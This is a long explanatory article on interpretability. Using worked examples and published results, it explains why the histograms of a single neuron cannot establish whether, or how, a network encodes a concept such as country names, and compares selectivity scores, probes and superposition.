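# Single neurons that separate a concept, and what they show about how a network stores it

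## Neurons, directions and what it means to store a concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, which the network computes from the previous list using weights it learned in training. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned have to work out which numbers, or combinations of numbers, go with which properties of the input. This work is called interpretability. An easy way to begin is to check each number separately to see whether it changes when the input contains a given concept.

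### A histogram of one component

A small text classifier might read a sentence and answer eight yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it names a country. In this example, the hidden layer between the sentence and the answers is a list of 64 numbers. The list is called the layer's activation vector, and each coordinate of it is a component. "Neuron", "unit" and "activation dimension" are other words for a component, although *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" only for layers whose architecture sets the individual coordinates apart, usually by applying a function to each one separately.

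The classifier's hidden layer is of this kind. For each component i, the network first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers plus a bias, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. It then applies the ReLU function, hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

A researcher can feed the network a thousand sentences that name a country and a thousand that do not, record the value of component 17 for each, and draw one histogram per group. Each histogram shows a marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one component's values over a set of inputs, ignoring the other 63 components. The result can depend on whether the researcher records the values before or after the ReLU. If the values are near −3 for country sentences and near −1 for the others, the two histograms differ clearly before the ReLU, but after it both are a single bar at zero.

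A direction gives each component of the layer a weight, and the value along it is the weighted sum a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a₆₄h₆₄. A single component is a direction with only one non-zero weight. The layer has a linear encoding of country names if the value along some direction is above a threshold when the sentence names a country and below it otherwise. Researchers look for such a direction by training a linear probe, a small classifier (usually logistic regression) that learns the weights and the threshold from labelled examples while the network stays fixed.

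In a nonlinear encoding, no single direction and threshold can separate the concept. A simple example is a concept encoded as distance from a centre. Suppose two components, h₁ and h₂, place each sentence on a plane. Country sentences fall evenly inside a disc of radius 1 around the point (4, 4), and all other sentences fall evenly on a ring of radius 3 around the same point. A straight line that keeps the whole disc on one side leaves at least 60% of the ring on that side too, so no linear probe on these two components can separate the two groups. A nonlinear probe, which may also use squares, products or distances, can separate them by answering yes when (h₁ − 4)² + (h₂ − 4)² is below 4.

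The histograms for h₁ alone do differ, though. Its values lie between 3 and 5 for country sentences and between 1 and 7 for the others, so the first histogram is narrow and the second is wide. h₁ isn't special in this respect, because every other direction in the plane gives two histograms with the same widths.

### Three claims about component 17

Suppose the two histograms for component 17 differ. Three claims are then easy to run together:

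- Sentences that name a country give the component different values from sentences that do not.
- The component's value tells whether a sentence names a country.
- The network uses the component to represent country names.

Only the difference in values follows directly from the histograms. Reading the label from those values is harder. Suppose each group's values before the ReLU form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 1.0 and 1.1. With 10,000 sentences per group, the gap is about seven standard errors wide, too wide to be plausibly due to chance, yet the best threshold sorts only 52% of the sentences correctly. Accuracy also depends on which rules are allowed for reading the label. In the disc-and-ring case, with equal numbers in both groups, a threshold on h₁ gets about 70% of the sentences right at best, while the rule "yes if h₁ lies between 3 and 5" gets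 about 89%.

A histogram of the component's activations cannot show whether the network uses the component, because that depends on the rest of the network. For example, country names begin with a capital letter, so a component that responds to capital letters in the middle of a sentence will differ between the two groups. A probe may identify country names from it fairly well, even if the component has no influence on the network's answer to the country question.

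*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes whether a feature can be read from a layer and whether the network uses it. Both definitions assume a particular model, layer, distribution of inputs and definition of the feature, along with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The layer represents the feature linearly if, for some weights W and offset b, W·h(x) + b predicts the label y(x) from the layer's activations h(x) with an average error of at most ε. The network uses that representation if a specified edit of h(x) produces the matching change in the output. A layer can pass the prediction test and fail the editing test. The result also depends on the choices made in advance. For example, the capital-letter component would pass on ordinary text but fail on text without capitals.

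The word "feature" has the same problem. Elhage and colleagues find it hard to define and prefer not to commit to one definition. One of their working definitions is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They apply the same standard to a single neuron. A neuron for "blue" has a large value on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it.

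Even a causally relevant component may not represent a concept on its own. In the disc-and-ring case, a network that computes the distance from the centre needs h₁ to do so, so h₁ is causally relevant to the country answer, and its histograms differ by class. But the distance in the plane is what represents country names, and h₁ is one of the two coordinates used to compute it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

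Many components respond to more than one concept, and researchers call them polysemantic if those concepts look unrelated to a human observer. Barez and colleagues are again stricter, requiring that interventions on the component's high values affect the network's behaviour for each concept. By that standard, a pair of histograms cannot show that a neuron is polysemantic or that it stands for one thing.

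People often confuse polysemanticity, which is an observation, with superposition, which is one explanation of it. The explanation starts from what Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation, in which each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, and the features may depend on the input in very nonlinear ways. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features in this way than its activation vector has components. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature looks like the faint presence of others.

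For example, a layer can store three features in two components by giving them the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer takes the weighted sum along its direction and applies a ReLU. When only A is present, at strength 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the next layer reads A at its correct strength and nothing else. When A and B are both present, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer finds the right two features at half their strength. When all three are present, they cancel and the layer holds (0, 0). The scheme therefore works best if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom present together. A space with many dimensions also has far more room than this plane for directions that are nearly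 perpendicular.

The second component in this example rises with B and falls with C, so it is polysemantic. This is unavoidable because three features cannot each have their own component when there are only two.

A component can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough components for all its features, because the features may lie along directions rotated from the component axes. Suppose two components both rest at 1. A mention of food adds 1 to each, and a country name adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first component now responds to both food and countries. But the two features lie along perpendicular directions, so both can be recovered exactly. Half the difference between the components gives country, and half their sum, less 1, gives food. Rotating the axes therefore separates the two concepts completely, which no rotation can do under superposition.

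Nonlinear representations produce the same appearance. If distance from a centre carries one concept and the angle around the centre carries another, each component of the plane varies with both. The layer might also use a compositional code, in which only whole patterns of components have meaning. Ten components that are either on or off can give each of 1,024 memorised items its own pattern. Each component would be on for half the items, and those items might have nothing in common. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a code in its pure form, but a network under pressure to memorise might come close.

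Barez and colleagues point out that a concept, as a reusable unit of information inside a network, need not match any category that people have a name for. A component that responds to what seem like unrelated topics may be tracking a single quantity that the researcher has not thought of.

The remedy depends on the cause. Rotated features require a change of axes. Superposition requires a list of more directions than the activation vector has components. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from such a list. Neither tool is suited to a ring or a binary code.

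### Neurons, directions, or neither

Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single cells that each stand for a single thing. People who study artificial networks hold roughly three positions.

On one view, some neurons are meaningful units and deserve study as they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accept that concepts need not line up with neurons, but object that "not all neuron-based representations are uninterpretable". They trace how a language model's output is produced by the neurons in its MLP layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each component separately. An advantage of this approach is that the neurons already exist, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs extra training and its directions are a second network's approximation of the first. The unit of study can also be a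 group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups that support recurring behaviours.

The more common view is that features are directions and most neurons are mixtures. Anthropic, the AI company where much of this work began, compares neurons to letters and features to words, because each feature combines many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that one cannot identify a language model's features by watching individual neurons. On this view, component 17 may well separate country sentences from others, but most likely because the country direction is one of many that have some weight on it.

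A decent argument for directions is that every layer begins with weighted sums of the previous one, so it can read a direction in one step but has to build several components to measure a distance. Elhage and colleagues concede that nonlinear representations are possible but suspect they will generally be inefficient for networks. The claim that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

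Lewis Smith, who was then working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, objects to this hypothesis in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguishes a weak form, in which some of the features that networks use are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. He thinks the evidence supports the weak form well, but that people move from it to the strong form without noticing. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong form the assumption that every direction has a single meaning a human can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the whole network.

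Smith uses a simple example to argue against the added assumption that directions have readable meanings. A program that repeats an operation keeps a counter. The counter has a clear job, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and someone who looked only at which inputs make it large would struggle to say what it is. A direction could hold such a counter, so the example is not an argument against linearity.

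Smith's argument against the strong form borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program that searches hundreds of moves deep may prefer one move to another because of the search as a whole, although no part of the program contains the reason. The strong form also risks a regress. If a network decides how a knight moves by looking up an inner statement of the rule, other machinery has to apply that statement, and eventually some machinery must behave correctly without looking up another one. In a later review of his own essay, Smith thought that he had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

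One can defend the strong form by changing what counts as a feature. If the two coordinates in the disc-and-ring case are the features, the layer is perfectly linear again, and country names are something the network computes from them later. Elhage and colleagues note that features can be redefined this way, and doing so isn't illegitimate. But if features can always be redefined to keep the hypothesis true, it no longer predicts anything about a concept that the researcher picked beforehand. For language models, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are universal, disentangled linear directions "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features.

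By contrast, Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They would rather ask about one feature in one place than ask the general question. For the classifier, the questions are whether some weighted sum of these 64 numbers predicts country names on these sentences within an error agreed in advance, and whether editing the numbers along the direction those weights define changes the network's answer to the country question.

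## What one component's distributions can prove

If component 17 is distributed differently over country sentences than over the rest, the whole activation vector must be too, because component 17 is one of its coordinates. A difference in a single component therefore proves that the layer carries some information about country names, at least for sentences like those in the sample.

One component's distributions also set a lower limit on how much information all the components together carry about the group. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the two groups are equally large, the best rule for guessing the group is right with probability (1 + distance)/2. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A quantitative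 Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions*, point out that projecting the data onto fewer dimensions can never increase this distance. Looking at a single component is such a projection, so if some rule that uses only component 17 gets 75% of the sentences right, some rule that uses all 64 components gets at least 75%.

The histograms of component 17 set no upper limit, and they don't show what kind of rule would do best. Four small codes that can be worked out by hand illustrate how much the histograms leave undetermined. In each code, the two groups are the same size and the probabilities are exact, so there is no sampling error.

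### One direction spread over 64 components

Suppose the 64 components vary independently, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and a country name raises each component's average by 0.5.

A common measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random country sentence has a higher value than a random other sentence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here the difference between the two values follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC of one component is Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The best threshold on the component sorts 60% of the sentences correctly.

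When all 64 components are added up, the gap between the two averages grows to 64 × 0.5 = 32, while the standard deviation grows only to √64 = 8, because independent noise partly cancels. The averages are then 4 standard deviations apart. The AUC of the sum is Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, and the best threshold sorts 98% of the sentences correctly.

This layer has a single country direction, with equal weight on all 64 components. A researcher who checked the components one by one, with a thousand sentences per group, would find a gap of about 11 standard errors in each and might report 64 weak country neurons instead. Along any direction at an angle θ to the country direction, the groups are 4 cos θ standard deviations apart. For a single component, cos θ is 1/8, so the gap is 0.5 standard deviations. A direction with random weights also has a root-mean-square cosine of 1/8, so component 17 separates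 country sentences about as well as a typical random direction does. Removing component 17 from the sum lowers the sum's AUC only from 0.9977 to 0.9975.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) shows the same effect with two variables. The two classes are centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each variable has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Averaging the variables leaves the centres 2 apart but divides the standard deviation by √2. The second variable helps because its noise is independent of the first's, even though it looks redundant because both have the same relation to the class.

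Correlated noise reduces the gain from summing components. If every pair of the 64 components had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 21.6 instead of 8, and its AUC would drop to 0.85. With a correlation of 1, the sum would be no better than component 17 alone. Each of the 64 pairs of histograms would look the same in all three cases. So even if a researcher knows the code is linear, the separate histograms do not determine how well the layer as a whole separates the concept.

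Information about a concept can also be spread so thinly that no component stands out. In *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, Helmbold and Long (2012) simulated 100,000 yes-or-no variables. A thousand of these matched the class label, or its opposite, 60% of the time, and the other 99,000 were coin flips. They gave a learning algorithm only 100 labelled examples. In a sample that small, about 5,600 of the coin flips will match the label or its opposite at least 60 times by luck, compared with about 540 of the relevant variables, so nobody could confidently pick out a relevant one. Yet a majority vote over a large set of variables, most of them irrelevant, classified more than 90% of new examples correctly.

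Helmbold and Long also prove a bound that explains the result. Suppose n variables vote, k of them match the label with probability 1/2 + γ, and the rest are coin flips. If all n are independent given the class, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2γ²k²/n). With 1,000 relevant voters, 3,000 irrelevant ones and γ = 0.1, that is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The signal grows in proportion to the number of relevant voters, while the noise grows only with the square root of the total number of voters. The bound depends heavily on the independence assumption, because a big enough block of irrelevant variables that always vote together would swamp the relevant ones. Still, failing to find a separating component in a small sample is weak evidence against a linear encoding.

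### Parity and the Cramér–Wold theorem

In a parity code, the concept depends on whether components have the same value. For example, suppose two components are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a sentence names a country when the two differ. Country sentences lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the others lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The first component is +1 for half the country sentences and half the others, so its histograms for the two groups are identical. The second component's histograms are also identical. But the two components together determine the label, because their product h₁h₂ is −1 for every country sentence and +1 for every other sentence. Guyon and Elisseeff use a version of this example, with clumps of points at the corners of a square, to warn against discarding variables that look useless on their own.

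The sum h₁ + h₂ does differ between the groups. It is always 0 for country sentences and either −2 or +2 for the others. Both groups average 0, so they differ only in spread, with variances of 0 and 4.

This is a case of the Cramér–Wold theorem, which Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936. If two distributions have the same projection onto every line, they are the same distribution. So if the distributions of the two groups' activation vectors differ in any way, some weighted sum of the components has a different distribution in each group.

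If every weighted sum of the components of the vector h has the same distribution in both groups, then the joint distributions are equal too. For any list of weights a, the average of exp(i a·h) depends only on the distribution of the weighted sum a·h. Taken over all a, these averages form the characteristic function of h, which determines the joint distribution.

The theorem requires every direction, though, and the components give only 64. In the parity code, the weighted sum a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ is ±(a₁ − a₂) for country sentences and ±(a₁ + a₂) for the others. These pairs of values coincide only if one of the weights is zero. The sum h₁ + 2h₂, for example, is ±1 for country sentences and ±3 for the others. So the two axes are the only directions in the plane that show no difference, and they are the two that a search through single neurons would check.

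Fewer directions can be enough. Fraiman and colleagues build on a theorem by Heppes, which implies that in the plane, k + 1 different lines will distinguish a distribution on k points from any other distribution. Each group in the parity code occupies two points, so three lines are enough, but two may not be, as the two axes show. If the possible points are known beforehand, one line is enough, as long as no two of the points land in the same place on it. For the corners of a square, every line except the two axes and the two diagonals can distinguish any two distributions. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025) describes later results for broader families of distributions, which random projections can distinguish if the moments do not grow too fast.

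These results don't guarantee that the difference will be easy to see. If we extend the parity code to all 64 components, so that a sentence names a country when an odd number of them are −1, any 63 components have the same joint distribution in both groups. The sum of all 64 is 2 more than a multiple of 4 for country sentences and a multiple of 4 for the others. But it has an average of 0 and a variance of 64 in both groups, and its possible values alternate between the two groups. Histogram bars of width 4, or a little noise, would make the two distributions look practically the same.

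### A folded code

Suppose that a layer stores the sum t = h₁ + 2h₂ in place of the two components. Country sentences then sit near the middle of the scale, at −1 and +1, and the others sit at the ends, at −3 and +3. The concept is folded, meaning that both ends of the scale stand for the same answer.

Suppose a neuron holds 5 + t, which is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Its value is 4 or 6 for country sentences and 2 or 8 for the others. Both groups average 5, but their variances are 1 and 9.

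The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the country sentence has a higher value than the other sentence. The country sentence has value 4 or 6 and the other sentence has value 2 or 8, so the country sentence is higher in two of the four equally likely pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.5, the same as for a component that has nothing to do with countries.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gives a different result, 0.5. It is the largest gap, over all cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups at or below the cut-off. Here the gap is largest at a cut-off of 2, which includes half of the other sentences and no country sentences. When the groups are equally large, the best threshold rule answers yes for every value above 3 and is right with probability (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%, but a rule that answers yes only between 3 and 7 is always right.

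So a researcher who ranked neurons by AUC would put this one at the bottom, although its value alone determines the label.

### Equal averages and logistic regression

A logistic probe on 5 + t would learn nothing, because the two groups have the same average. This holds for any number of components, and the proof uses only the two conditions that define the probe's optimum.

The probe gives each sentence a score f = w·h + b and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(f)) − y f, where the label y is 1 for country sentences and 0 for the others. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and w are zero:

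- the average of (p − y) is 0
- the average of (p − y)h is 0

Now try zero weights. Every sentence then gets the same p, and by the first condition this p equals π, the share of country sentences. Write μ₁ for the average activation vector of the country sentences and μ₀ for that of the others. The overall average is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, so the second condition becomes

π(πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀) − πμ₁ = π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁) = 0.

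Since neither group is empty, this is true exactly when μ₁ = μ₀. The loss is convex, so any point where the derivatives vanish is a minimum. Zero weights are therefore optimal if and only if the group averages are equal. When some components are redundant, other weights can achieve the same loss as zero weights, but they also give every sentence the same score.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activation vectors, proves a broader version of this result for any number of classes and every convex loss. Part of the argument is that, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each vector with its class average never raises the average loss. If all the class averages are equal, the predictor then gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

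The same paper proves that the class averages are equal exactly when the label has zero covariance with every component. This condition is an exception to most of what the parity code suggests about single components. A researcher can check it one component at a time, and the 64 separate averages determine whether a logistic probe on the whole layer can beat a constant guess, though not by how much.

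If the two groups have the same average on each of the 64 components, a component can separate them only by the spread or shape of its distribution. The disc and ring described earlier are an example, since both are centred at (4, 4). In such a layer the concept cannot have a linear encoding. If some direction had all country sentences above a threshold and all others below it, the groups' averages would differ along that direction, and therefore on at least one component. Equal averages on every component, plus one component whose histograms differ, therefore prove that the layer carries information about the concept and that any perfect readout must be nonlinear.

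A threshold can separate two groups well even when their averages are equal. Suppose a component is always 5 for country sentences, while for other sentences it is 4 in 90% of cases and 14 in the remaining 10%. Both averages are 5, so the probe assigns the component zero weight. But the raw value has an AUC of 0.9, and a threshold at 4.5 classifies 95% of the sentences correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither accuracy nor AUC is a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. When averages are equal, a linear score can still have a good AUC, but a logistic probe at its optimum gives every sentence the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 on its own training data.

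The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages. With a thousand sentences per group, the two averages of 5 + t would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance, since √((1 + 9)/1000) = 0.1. The probe would learn a small weight from that difference, and the weight would be useless on new sentences.

A component's averages for two classes can also be equal over the whole sample but differ greatly within subgroups. In the parity code, among sentences where h₁ = −1, h₂ is +1 for country sentences and −1 for the others, so its AUC is 1. Where h₁ = +1, the order is reversed and the AUC is 0. A country sentence from one subgroup always ties with a non-country sentence from the other, and each tie counts as 0.5. The four kinds of comparison are equally common, so the overall AUC is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5.

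He and colleagues found this kind of remainder in real image models. They used the method from *LEACE* to edit embeddings, the activation vectors that a model produces for its inputs, so that images with and without a given attribute had the same average embedding. They tested 85 pairs of attributes in four vision models, and in all four, classifiers could still detect the attribute among images with the same value of the other attribute in the pair. In chest X-rays, a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, which a probe that performed at chance on the full sample would not have shown.

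### The same quantity behind two ReLUs

The ReLU never sets the neuron 5 + t to zero. Suppose the layer instead passes t through two opposed neurons, h₊ = max(0, t) and h₋ = max(0, −t). Country sentences now lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others at (3, 0) and (0, 3).

Each neuron averages 0.5 for country sentences and 1.5 for the others. Their sum is the absolute value of t, which is 1 for every country sentence and 3 for every other sentence, so a threshold at 2 separates the two groups perfectly. The layer therefore encodes country names linearly, although t does not separate them linearly. Two neurons that are always active, such as 5 + t and 5 − t, could not do this. They add up to 10 for every sentence, and a weighted sum with unequal weights is just t scaled and shifted.

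The values a researcher sees in one neuron depend on where its ReLU cuts off the input. The table shows a neuron max(0, t + b) for five values of the bias b. Its last column gives the chance that a sentence without a country has a higher value than one with a country, since this neuron tends to be higher when no country is present.

| Bias b | Values with a country | Values without | Averages with and without | AUC for "no country" |
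|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 6 | 2, 8 | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 5 | 2 and 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.625 |
| −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

The gap between the averages is (3 − |b|)/2, except that it never exceeds 1 or falls below 0. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5 in every row except the last, where the neuron is silent.

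A researcher would probably describe these neurons very differently from one another, even though every row describes the same quantity t and only the bias changes. With a bias of −2, the neuron is active only on sentences without a country, and its AUC makes it a fair candidate for a "no country" neuron. With a bias of 5, it has no linear signal. In a network whose neurons have different biases, one folded quantity could shift the average of one neuron and change the spread of another. A later section examines a trained network with a folded code of this kind.

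A neuron with equal averages and unequal spreads therefore doesn't show that the network encodes the concept nonlinearly. The neuron 5 + t could be in the same layer as h₊ and h₋, where a linear probe would read the concept without error. Only the averages of all the components together can rule out a linear readout.

### Different codes behind the same histograms

Conversely, a difference in averages does not prove a linear encoding either. Suppose a researcher has the histograms of two neurons but no record of which values occurred together. For country sentences, each neuron is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For other sentences, each is 0 half the time and 3 half the time. The opposed pair h₊ and h₋ fits these histograms, and so do at least three other codes.

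| How the two neurons combine | With a country | Without a country | Best linear threshold | Best rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed in both groups | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 3) | 100% | 100% |
| Opposed with a country, equal without | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (3, 3) | 75% | 75% or more, in fact 100% |
| Independent in both groups | all pairs of 0 and 1 | all pairs of 0 and 3 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
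| Equal in both groups | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (3, 3) | 75% | 75% |

In the opposed code, a threshold on the sum of the two values separates the groups perfectly. If the two neurons have equal values for sentences without a country, the concept is present whenever the values differ, much as in the parity code. No straight line can then separate the groups, because the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) lies on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3). In the other two codes, the point (0, 0) occurs in both groups, so any probe makes mistakes, even a nonlinear one of unlimited complexity. The same four histograms are therefore compatible with a perfect linear code, a perfect nonlinear code, and a layer that has lost part of the information.

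Guyon and Elisseeff give a smoother version. They keep the class centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and the histograms of both variables practically unchanged, but vary the shape of the cloud of points around each centre. For round clouds, the sum of the variables has an AUC of 0.977, against 0.921 for either variable alone. If the clouds are long and thin and lie along the line between the centres, adding the second variable gains almost nothing. If the thin clouds lie across that line, the sum separates the classes almost perfectly. A method that scores variables one at a time gives the same result in all three cases.

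A component can be essential to a linear code even if its histograms are identical with and without the concept. Let h₁ be pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let h₂ be the same noise, plus 0.5 if the sentence names a country. Then h₁ has the same distribution in both groups, and h₂ has an AUC of only 0.64. But subtracting h₁ from h₂ cancels the noise, leaving 0.5 for every country sentence and 0 for every other sentence. A search that kept only separating neurons would discard h₁, which this perfect readout needs.

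Plotting components in pairs can recover some of the missing information, and would distinguish all the codes in the table. It would not identify every code, however. In a parity code over three components, each component is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on whether an odd number of them are −1. Any two components take all four combinations equally often in both groups, so every pairwise plot looks the same for both. The groups differ only in a plot of all three components or along a direction that gives weight to all three.

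## How components are scored against a concept

A layer of 64 components has 2,016 pairs to plot, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore usually go back to looking at one component at a time. They reduce each component's histograms to a single number, rank the components by it, and examine only those at the top.

### From labelled inputs to a ranking

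For the classifier with 64 components, the screening has five steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each one by whether it names a country.
2. Run the sentences through the network and record all 64 components for each.
3. Give each component a score for how much its values differ between the two groups.
4. Rank the components by score.
5. Recompute the scores of the top components on new sentences.

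A language model computes a value for each component at every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher must either label individual tokens or average the component's values over the sentence. The score is then computed from only two lists, the component's values and the labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that methods from 19 studies fit this form, although they look very different. In some methods, people judge whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most, while in others a language model predicts the activations from the description.

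The fifth step is needed because the top-ranked component often ranks first partly by luck. Suppose none of the 64 components had anything to do with countries, and the researcher used 50 sentences per group. Each component's AUC would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest of the 64 would typically be about 0.64. In the code that spread one direction over 64 components, each component's true AUC is also about 0.64. On new sentences, the lucky component's AUC would fall to about 0.5, while the AUC of a component in the spread-out code would stay near 0.64.

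### What each score detects

The simplest score is the difference between the two groups' averages. Researchers often divide it by the component's standard deviation so that components with large values do not automatically rank first.

Rank-based scores use only the order of the values. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test sorts all the sentences by value and adds up the ranks of the n₁ country sentences. Subtracting the smallest possible total, n₁(n₁ + 1)/2, and dividing by the number of country/non-country pairs gives the AUC. The test therefore adds a p-value to the AUC but no new information about the component. For sentences that come in pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones.

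Average precision also depends only on order. The researcher goes down the sorted list from the highest value and, at each country sentence, notes what share of the sentences so far name a country. Average precision is the average of these shares. It is 1 for perfect separation and about the share of country sentences in the data for a useless component.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the component's value v reduces uncertainty about the label y:

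I = Σ p(v, y) log₂ [p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y))]

With two equally large groups, mutual information runs from 0 bits to 1 bit. It doesn't matter which values go with which group, as long as the groups' values differ. In practice the researcher has to sort continuous values into bins, which inflates the estimate when the sample is small. With 10 bins and 100 sentences, a component unrelated to countries gets an estimate of about 0.065 bits on average, which is higher than the true value of about 0.045 bits for a component whose average differs between the groups by half a standard deviation.

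Some scores use only how often a component is positive. The main one is the entropy of the groups' activation rates, scaled to sum to one. It is low if the component is active almost only on one group.

The table shows these scores for four made-up components, with the same number of sentences in each group. "SD" is the standard deviation and "KS" is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

| Component | With a country | Without | Gap in averages | AUC | KS | Mutual information | Entropy of rates |
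|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | average 1, SD 1 | average 0, SD 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.16 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Wider | average 0, SD 3 | average 0, SD 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.27 bits | 1 bit |
| Always positive | average 10, SD 0.5 | average 5, SD 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 1 bit |
| Rarely active | 1 in 10% of cases, else 0 | always 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 bits | 0 bits |

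The first three components have bell-shaped distributions. The rarely active component gets the best possible entropy score, and the always positive one scores as badly as any, even though it separates the groups almost perfectly.

Like the neuron 5 + t in the folded code, the wider component has equal averages and an AUC of 0.5, so a ranking by mean difference, rank-sum test or AUC would put it at the bottom. This happens whenever both distributions are symmetric around the same centre, whatever their standard deviations. Yet the best rule for predicting the label from the wider component is right 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the shifted component. The KS distance reflects a difference in spread but understates it, because it counts the gap on only one side of the centre. Of the scores in the table, only mutual information correctly ranks the wider component above the shifted one.

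A rank-based score can detect such cases with little extra computation if we apply it to each value's distance from the component's median as well as to the value itself. For the wider component, the AUC of that distance is 0.80.

### Four measures on AlexNet

In the 2010s, some researchers reported that image networks contain hidden units that act as "object detectors", while others found that highly selective units were not especially important to the network. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the two groups had measured selectivity differently. They compared four measures on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, using the 721,536 images it classified correctly.

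Precision here is the share of the most common category among the 100 images that activate a unit most. Class-mean selectivity is (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is the unit's highest average activation for any category and μ₀ is its average activation over all images outside that category. Top-class selectivity is the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image from another category does. Localist selectivity, the strictest measure, requires that share to be 100%.

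In the three hidden layers studied, average precision was between 10% and 15%, and average class-mean selectivity was between 0.49 and 0.85. But average top-class selectivity was below 0.25%, and no hidden unit passed the localist test.

One unit had a precision of 95% for monarch butterflies, well above the 75% that earlier work required of an object detector, but its most common response to a monarch butterfly was zero. This is possible because precision covers only the 100 images that activate the unit most, which can include at most 8% of the category's 1,240 or so images.

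For another unit, different measures gave different top categories. Its class-mean selectivity was highest for maypoles, at 0.813, with chainsaws close behind at 0.808, but the most common category among its top 100 images was orangutans, with 14%. A score of 0.81 means that the unit's average activation for maypoles is about ten times its average for everything else. Several of the 1,000 categories can reach that ratio, so a high score doesn't mean that the unit responds almost exclusively to one category.

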